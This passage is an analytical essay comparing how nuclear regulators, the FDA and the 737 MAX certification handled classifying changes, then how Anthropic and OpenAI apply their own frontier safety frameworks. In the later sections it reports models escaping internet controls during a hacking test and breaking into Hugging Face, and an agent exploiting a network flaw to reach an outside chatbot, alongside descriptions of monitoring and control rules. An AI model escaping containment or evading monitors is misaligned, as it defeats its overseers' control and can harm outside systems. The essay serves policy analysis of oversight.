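
The last criterion prevents an operator from making an unacceptable change acceptable by choosing a different calculation. If the original calculation puts the fuel above its temperature limit when the pump takes 14 seconds, but a newer computer model keeps it below, the operator can't switch models and proceed unless the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or the NRC has already approved the new model for that use.

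The safety analysis report also gives the operator a much more specific baseline than ICANN had for Trademark+50. Almost any pump would be consistent with a policy of "keep the reactor cool", but it is much harder to claim that 14 seconds merely implements a figure of 10 seconds. However, the baseline moves because the rule treats the report as already including changes from earlier evaluations, so a plant could in principle make a series of minimal increases that add up to a larger one.

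"More than minimal" has also been hard to interpret. Until 1999 the main test was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and operators applied it inconsistently. NRC (1999) records that the Commission told its staff to write a new rule that would allow "minimal" increases. Seventeen years later, the Inspector General found that inspectors were still unsure what that meant. One with more than ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out, but the office in charge of the process thought the existing guidance was the best ever written on the subject. NCSG's complaint about "materially" and "significantly" at ICANN would apply here too, except that NRC inspectors have the authority to decide what the words mean in a given case.

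Those inspectors see only a sample of the operators' decisions. In one case an operator wanted to install a device to protect safety equipment from flooding, and its staff concluded from the screening that the device needed no full evaluation. NRC inspectors later read the records and agreed. Operators must keep records of plant changes until their licence ends, and records of procedure changes for five years. They must also send the NRC summaries at least every 24 months. The NRC planned to stop reviewing these summaries in October 2016 and rely on inspections, so an operator's written reasons matter mainly because an inspector may ask for them.

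NRC staff estimated in 2015 that about 5 of the 475 yearly screenings for each reactor led to an evaluation. Operators applied for about one amendment per site every ten years solely because of the eight criteria, or one for about every 4,750 screenings at a site with a single reactor. The estimates don't show why applications were so rare. Engineers may rarely propose anything risky, or they may adjust a design until it meets none of the criteria, which would be a good result. But operators save time and money by avoiding an amendment, so they may also be giving themselves the benefit of the doubt.

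When an operator classifies a change wrongly, the NRC can treat the mistake as an inspection finding. It can also take formal enforcement action if the mistake interfered with regulation, for example because the operator didn't get approval for a change that needed it. Staff told the Inspector General that the guidance on how serious a violation had to be was unclear. The Inspector General had also investigated how the NRC oversaw the use of the rule when San Onofre, a California plant, replaced its steam generators. The NRC responded with more training, changes to its internal procedures and a notice restating its position.

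In July 2026, the NRC proposed loosening parts of the rule. Under its proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, operators could satisfy the first two criteria with numbers from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often various failures would lead to damage. The main numbers would be the frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of a large early release of radiation. The model would have to cover the proposed change, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and backup layers of protection. This would make "minimal" easier to apply, although operators could still rely on engineering judgement instead.

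The proposal would also relax the eighth criterion. An operator could change its methods of calculation without separate approval if it followed a model-testing programme that the NRC had approved for that method. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate models, which is plausible, since they must apply for permission to use them. But the change would also weaken the protection against operators picking a convenient calculation, to a degree that would depend on how strictly the NRC reviewed each programme. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, quoted in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, hoped the Commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

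### Medical software that keeps changing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the United States. If a device's software uses AI, the manufacturer may want to retrain it every few months, and a new marketing application each time would be slow for everyone. The FDA therefore uses predetermined change control plans, which let it authorise a set of future modifications as part of the original marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

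A company whose software marks possible fractures on X-rays might write a plan like this (the details are invented):

- **Modifications:** retrain the software on images from additional makes of X-ray machine.
- **Method:** test each new version on images that the company kept out of the training, and release it only if it finds at least 95% of the fractures and raises no more false alarms than the old version.
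- **Impact assessment:** a new version might do worse on older machines, so the company will report results for each make separately and hold back any version that falls below the standard on one of them.

If the FDA authorises the plan and a new version passes, the company can release that version without applying again. If the version finds only 93% of fractures, the plan doesn't permit its release. The plan also wouldn't allow the company to add a feature that detects tumours, however well the feature performed, because nobody described it to the FDA.

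The latest version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and the labelling and quality-system duties that come with a plan. The guidance also includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission. It only makes recommendations, and Knobbe Martens quote the FDA's usual statement that such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. Permission to make changes comes from the marketing authorisation, which includes the plan.

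The FDA's approach has an advantage in timing because the software company must commit itself to a standard before it knows whether the next version will meet it. A nuclear operator usually has a particular pump in mind when it fills in the evaluation, so it has a reason to find that none of the criteria apply, much as ICANN's members had reasons to prefer one label. The software company would still like a broad plan, but the FDA reads the plan before authorising it. An operator may also make a change that nobody foresaw if it meets none of the eight criteria, whereas such a change falls outside a device maker's plan.

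A plan works only for changes that the company can describe in advance. A company that doesn't know what changes it will want in two years can either leave them out and apply later, or write a plan vague enough to include them. A plan to "improve accuracy" would permit nearly anything, so the FDA has to insist on detail if the plan is to be a meaningful limit. The company also makes the first decision about whether a change fits the plan. If it decides wrongly and releases a version that needed a new submission, it is selling a device without the required authorisation, which can make the device "adulterated" or "misbranded" under US law.

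### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines mounted higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply upwards relative to the oncoming air, thrust from these engines could push it up further and risk a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

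*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how Boeing described MCAS. After an 18-month investigation drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, the staff found that in 2013 Boeing deliberately tried to keep MCAS from being defined as a new function, to avoid higher costs and a greater impact on certification and pilot training.

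They cite an internal Boeing email of 7 June 2013 for this finding, with "MCAS/Speed Trim" in its subject line. Speed Trim was an automatic system already on the 737. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes the record of the meeting: "If we emphasize MCAS is a new function", there might be "greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees therefore described MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that an authorised representative, a Boeing employee acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed with the decision.

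At ICANN, outsiders had to infer from people's positions why they preferred one label, but Boeing's staff wrote down the consequences they wanted to avoid. Their wording is still narrower than some of the claims about it. CBS News reported that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters Boeing staff had agreed in 2013 never to talk about MCAS outside the company. The quoted sentence is bad, but it is about what to emphasise.

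An FAA requirement that pilots train in a simulator could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone, CBS News reported. On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's senior leaders approved a redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA agreed, and pilots then flew the aircraft with a manual that did not mention the system.

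According to the committee's preliminary findings, quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its newness to avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA, which therefore lacked information it needed to question Boeing's description of the system. In 2015, Boeing engineers and an authorised representative raised concerns about the single sensor. They didn't pass those concerns on to the FAA, and no specific regulation required them to.

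Boeing replied that the description was accurate. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told the committee in writing that "MCAS is an extension of the pre-existing Speed Trim function". John Hamilton, then chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, similarly said that a planned MCAS warning light was dropped because the existing Speed Trim light would cover it. Both Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff answered that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault.

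Boeing may well have been right about the engineering, but an extension of an old function can still fail in a new way. Boeing would have found it harder to avoid a test like the sixth nuclear criterion by choosing a name, because that test depends on whether a malfunction could have a different result. Boeing could still have answered it wrongly or withheld the simulator result. The FAA might also have missed the reliance on one sensor even if Boeing had called MCAS new. The committee blamed engineering assumptions, management failures and weak oversight, and the label was only one part of these. The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported.

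### What a multi-stakeholder body can borrow

| | Nuclear plants | AI medical software | MCAS on the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change? | The operator | The FDA authorises the plan; the manufacturer decides whether a change fits it | Boeing, with the agreement of an employee acting for the FAA |
| What record is there? | A written evaluation, kept for inspectors | The authorised plan and the manufacturer's quality records | Internal emails and documents, which the committee obtained after the crashes |
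| Who can challenge it? | NRC inspectors; outsiders if there is an amendment proceeding | The FDA | The FAA, if it knew enough to do so |
| What follows a wrong classification? | An inspection finding or enforcement | A new submission, and possibly enforcement | Here, a redesign after two crashes |

Governance bodies could most easily copy the requirement to explain in writing why a change does not need outside approval. If ICANN's staff had been required to name the most specific decision that Trademark+50 changed and explain why the change did not need to go to the Council, they would have had to address the exact-match rule directly. This need not take much work, since nuclear operators write less about changes that matter less.

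Sampling would also help, because ICANN's Council relies mostly on review teams to bring disputes to it. An NRC inspector can review a decision that nobody has complained about. A council could likewise review a few implementation decisions each year, provided that the reviewers did not work for whoever had made them. The 737 MAX case strongly supports that condition, as well as a duty to hand over unfavourable evidence along with the proposed label.

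Advance approval is harder to apply to a multi-stakeholder body. Members could agree on a range of acceptable implementations and let staff choose within it. But the FDA is one agency and can reject a vague plan, whereas members who disagree about a policy may prefer vague wording because it lets them all vote for it.

Another difference is that the NRC can refuse an amendment or penalise an operator, whereas a multi-stakeholder body has only the powers that its members or their contracts give it. The regulators also start with more agreement about what they are trying to prevent. Engineers can argue over whether a pump makes an accident more likely, but they all want to avoid the accident. For Trademark+50, ICANN could not have used a calculation of a "minimal increase" to decide how to weigh a trademark owner's losses against a stranger's right to use a word.

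These systems set out when a regulator must review a change, but not when the people it affects should have a say. Outsiders can contest an amendment in NRC proceedings, which will usually follow a 12-month schedule under new rules described in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. People who live near the plant can therefore contest the pump change if it needs an amendment, but the operator's own engineers first judge whether it does.

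## Who sets the rules and who applies them at frontier AI developers

A nuclear operator's engineers judge for themselves whether a new pump needs approval, but the NRC wrote the criteria they use. Frontier AI developers mostly write the criteria as well as apply them. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined what the frameworks commit each company to do, using standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments depend heavily on who interprets the text.

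Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a membership like the GNSO's that could claim policy for itself. The closest parallel to ICANN's division is within each company, where directors approve or oversee the safety framework and executives apply it. Outsiders mostly learn about decisions after they are made. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had amended it four more times by July. OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework, but as of late November it seems not to have published a new version, which leaves the April 2025 version in force.

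### From acceptable risk to release

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at biology. Before customers can use it, and for as long as they do, the company has to make seven kinds of decision:

1. It decides how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and for what benefit.
2. It sets capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological or chemical weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
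3. It chooses the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, such as classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and defences against theft of the weights.
4. It tests the model and decides whether it has crossed the threshold.
5. It tries to break the safeguards and decides whether they are good enough.
6. It decides whether to release the model, and to whom.
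7. It makes adjustments after the release. It might loosen a filter that keeps refusing biology students, or connect the model to laboratory software.

The first three decisions look like policy and the other four like implementation. But both companies have left the first so open that they have to make it again for each model or report. Anthropic must explain in its regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to weighing the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards in place, then deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither document sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

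The fourth decision requires judgement, although it looks the most factual. OpenAI first runs automated tests with performance levels fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". It also treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users with better tools may get more out of it later. This is sensible, but an outsider can't check a holistic judgement the way an NRC inspector can check whether 14 seconds is longer than 10.

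When the evidence is unclear, a model's safeguards can depend heavily on which answer the company assumes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. "Critical" is the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have gone more than three weeks without the extra protection.

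Anthropic handled similar doubts differently in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy's web page that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, because it had promised one for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The public therefore got much of the analysis that the opposite finding would have produced, but only because of this separate promise, whereas at OpenAI the doubt itself was enough to trigger the stronger safeguards.

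The fifth decision has become more important as the rules for the third have become vaguer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of the result they should achieve. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand. Since February 2026, it has mostly recommended a "strong argument" that the risk is low for stronger models, with examples of what the argument will probably need.

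Anthropic has good reasons for this. A fixed test can miss a new danger, and a fixed list of controls can force a company to spend money on the wrong one. But whoever judges the argument now makes choices that the list used to fix in advance. Anthropic points out that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance. Both companies have moved towards something like ICANN's one-sentence trademark policy and away from something like its rule about exact matches.

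### Who decides at Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most of the decisions under Anthropic's policy. The officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report on what the company's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe and which safeguards are in place. Colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer then approve the report and make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. Afterwards they send the report to the Board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

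Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In both cases Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", the kind of word NCSG objected to at ICANN.

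The Board has more power over the text. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust, so executives cannot amend the policy alone. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. This separation of policy from implementation is fairly clear, but the officer's duties also include judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. The officer can decide what the word "significantly" means in a particular case, for example, without the Board's approval.

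The same officer also receives reports of policy violations, which creates a potential conflict of interest. As a precaution, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously or to an executive who does not answer to the officer. When a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member. The Board also gets an update every quarter. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions and could challenge a misleading public version, but they would have to criticise their employer to do so.

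The policy contains no procedure for granting exceptions, and one is hardly necessary because few of its terms forbid a release. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, but describes its goals as public targets and not hard commitments. The company must track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report and disclose them, generally in the next report.

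Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must be so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The second condition is well designed because the officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can each declare that a report meets it, so no single person can block that finding. The first condition, however, depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about whether its model has crossed the threshold.

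Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for an outside review of any Risk Report. It must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly all of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But they receive the report within a week of when the Board and the Trust do, which is normally after the executives have approved it, so customers may already be using the model when the review arrives. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

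About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review. Like ICANN's review teams, the reviewers check whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether those procedures or its decisions were good.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule about releases. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. It committed to keeping risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, includes conditions for halting development, so Anthropic's pledge was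 not unusual.

Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports do help with that. But the rewrite also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations:

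- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

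Neither promise applies if several companies are evenly matched and one of them is careless, which seems more likely than the situations the promises cover. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. That may be sincere, but it leaves the decision to the people in charge at the time.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose five developers each have a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If one developer pauses, it falls only to 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. But if losing that developer's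 safety research raised the risk from each of the other four above roughly 1.25%, the pause would increase the total risk.

The flaw in the argument is that each of the five can truthfully report that its own model adds only about one percentage point, and go ahead on that basis, even if all of them think the combined risk of 4.9% is far too high. Anthropic partly recognises this. Its reports must acknowledge significant absolute risks, even where its own contribution is small. If it relies on a comparison with competitors when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also explain what it knows about their models and what it has done to encourage regulation.

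The Board and the Trust must also both approve the Risk Report if such a comparison "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. People other than the two executives then review the most contestable judgement in the policy. However, the executives are responsible for the report and can influence how large a role the comparison appears to play. An author who wants to avoid waiting for two more approvals has a reason to stress the safeguards and mention competitors only briefly. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has done this, but ICANN's members faced the same incentive when they chose between "policy" and "implementation".

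Fortune (2025) reported that under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company would consider releasing a model it judged to be a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". If every developer has a clause of this kind, the first to release such a model allows the others to consider releasing theirs.

### Who decides at OpenAI

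Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The group is in much the same position as the GNSO Council was during the Trademark+50 dispute. The main difference is that the Council represented people outside ICANN's staff, whereas the advisory group is part of OpenAI.

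In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks only partly overlap. The Frontier Governance Framework sorts abilities into numbered tiers, and its top tier for cyberattacks describes almost the same ability that OpenAI later found in Astra. It also counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

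At OpenAI, seven offices or groups may propose changes to the governance framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel and the Head of Preparedness. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and decide which updates the framework needs. "Material" changes go to the board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is less than a power to approve them. OpenAI must publish what it changed and why within 30 days of the update. At Anthropic, the Board must approve changes beforehand, and the new text is public by the time it applies.

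Before a release, OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. This rule, which resembles the nuclear operator's written evaluation, is a good one because it gives staff something to check when circumstances change. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update the report on its most capable models. It may leave the report unchanged if, for example, the models' abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month from release. OpenAI "may" consult outsiders, and it later added agreements with four embedded evaluators.

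Who does the preparedness work inside OpenAI is in dispute. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

The table compares how the two companies divide the decisions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes the rules? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the Board approves in consultation with the Trust | For the governance framework, executives or the Safety Advisory Group propose and the lawyers run the process; two boards see material changes |
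| Who applies them? | The chief executive and the officer | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can make exceptions? | No formal procedure; the officer interprets the policy | The leadership accepts remaining risk, and may take a rival's release into account |
| What does the board do about releases? | Sees Risk Reports after approval; must approve them itself if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Oversees through a committee |
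| What do outsiders see? | Redacted Risk Reports, and outside reviews in some cases | Reports on each major model at launch, and a record of material changes to the governance framework |

### OpenAI's new rules since August 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It also described new requirements:

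- Programs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation from other systems and from the internet.
- Automated monitors must cover all training by trial and reward, and all tests, in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff at once. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

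The monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, so this was a large commitment. OpenAI called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and said it would revise the framework to bring the safeguards together. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

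OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. The board committee oversees them, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and if colleagues disagree, the advisory group decides.

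At ICANN, people complained that staff were making policy and calling it implementation. OpenAI has adopted rules that most people would call policy, but so far it has put them only in blog posts. Posting the rules before revising the framework was probably right after a break-in, because disconnecting a dangerous test from the internet shouldn't wait for a redraft. But a rule in a blog post is easier to relax than one in the governance framework. The duty to publish a record of material changes within 30 days applies to the framework, so OpenAI could drop the 30-minute limit without having to explain the change under that provision.

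### Was the rule changed, or only applied?

The clearest disputed case at Anthropic is an amendment to its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. The standard set out how well Anthropic had to protect the weights of models above certain thresholds. It had covered attacks by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly the most capable employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described it as a minor revision to a footnote.

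Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat it was worried about involved large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a widely shared trick for getting past the filters was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it saw the danger as mostly sabotage by the model itself, which did not depend on theft. The argument about biology has a gap, because a single thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unfiltered model. Such a theft may still have been unlikely.

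The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard because it was about to fail it. Anthropic did not say in its changelog whether it could have met the earlier wording, which would settle the matter, and the reasons it gave did not obviously depend on anything learned that May. However, it issued the change as a new version of the policy rather than passing it off as implementation, and the old and new wording are available to compare. The published evidence shows that Anthropic made an ordinary judgement about a threat at a convenient moment and gave it a modest name, but not that it chose the name to avoid a review.

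An earlier case involved an unclear rule. The first version of the policy named some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act on its own. Anthropic replaced them with tasks it thought gave stronger evidence, but did not amend the policy. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it conceded that the policy could also be read as requiring an amendment. Nobody had specified whether the choice of tasks was part of the policy or a matter of implementation that staff could change. Anthropic raised the problem itself, and nothing suggests that it chose its interpretation to get a model released.

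The same review listed three other lapses. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold buffer in scale between the current model and a dangerous one. Of the four lapses, Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by improving its practice and to the other three by changing the policy. For example, it extended the time limit to six months because it thought rushing was making the tests worse. Each change is defensible, but unlike a nuclear operator, a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

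In 2026 Anthropic twice reworded its threshold for automating AI research. The first revision, in April, specified that a "doubling" of progress referred to what AI systems can do, not to researchers' productivity. Anthropic described this on its web page as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to reflect its intent better. The second revision, in July, addressed the harder case in which AI does much of the research but overall progress is no faster than before.

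A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to cross it depends on the speed of progress. Let r be the actual or expected rate of progress, c the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and h the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The test requires

r ≥ 2c and r ≥ 2h,

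and it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. Now suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to 40% of its historical best, so c = 0.4h, and that AI brings it back to r = h. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would have been, but r is only half of 2h. The model has not crossed this part of the threshold.

Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic acceleration. The trend may continue unchanged if other factors keep slowing research enough to cancel out the help from AI. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but people might also want outside review once AI does most of the research, whatever the speed. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings should cover some of that concern. But only the research threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so it determines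 when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report and when the two promises to delay can apply.

The July change therefore settled cases that could matter a great deal, and Anthropic's changelog calls it a revision of the threshold. Only the April change was labeled a clarification, the milder term, and this brought no procedural advantage because Anthropic's rules require the Board to approve every change to the policy. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and the evidence fits an unclear rule better than a label chosen for its consequences. Requiring Board approval for every change is an advantage over ICANN's arrangement in 2013, when calling a change implementation kept the members from deciding on it. The label would have mattered more at Anthropic if the officer had settled the July question by interpreting the policy without amending it.

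OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face raises a different problem, because no one was releasing anything. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were employees' use of models in their work and frontier training runs, and it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's account describes a judgement about where the danger lay that was badly wrong. Nothing published so far shows that anyone called the work a "test" to escape a review.

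A smaller incident on 20 September tested the new rules. An agent in a training run used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. Whether this delay complied with the rules depended on how staff ranked the alert. It far exceeded the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced a month earlier for alerts of the highest priority, but it may have complied if staff had ranked the alert lower. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

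The three stages announced in November could also produce disputes. At the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). A model has to pass alignment tests before employees can use it in their ordinary work, where it has access to the company's code and internal messages. A team that wants to use a promising model early therefore has a reason to describe its project as research. Research projects can be large, as in OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents that it set to work on a single mathematical problem.

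## What laws and agreements already send to outside review

Under OpenAI's November 2026 rules, its own staff decide whether a project counts as research or is ready for wider use. Several recent laws and agreements bring outsiders into such decisions. The outsiders' powers vary widely, although people tend to call all of these arrangements "independent oversight".

The arrangements below include a lot of expert audit and some government power, but none lets a multi-stakeholder body decide about a release. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An expert auditor might test the safeguards and publish an opinion that they are weak, but the company could release the model anyway. A government agency whose approval was required could refuse the release without anyone else's agreement. In a multi-stakeholder decision, representatives of groups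 such as software companies, hospitals, civil liberties groups and governments would settle the terms of the release together, roughly as the GNSO's members do for domain names.

### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Two events create further duties:

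- If a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

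Neither event triggers outside review, and the developer decides whether either has occurred. The law limits this discretion slightly by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how it decides that a modified model needs a new report. The developer therefore sets its test in advance, as in the FDA's change control plans, but no California agency has to approve it. A developer could write a test that only a much more capable model would meet, then loosen the misuse filters on an existing model without a new report.

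California's SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. The company can avoid such a failure by amending the framework first.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This is one of the few provisions that apply to models nobody plans to release. SB 53 does not give the office power to halt this use.

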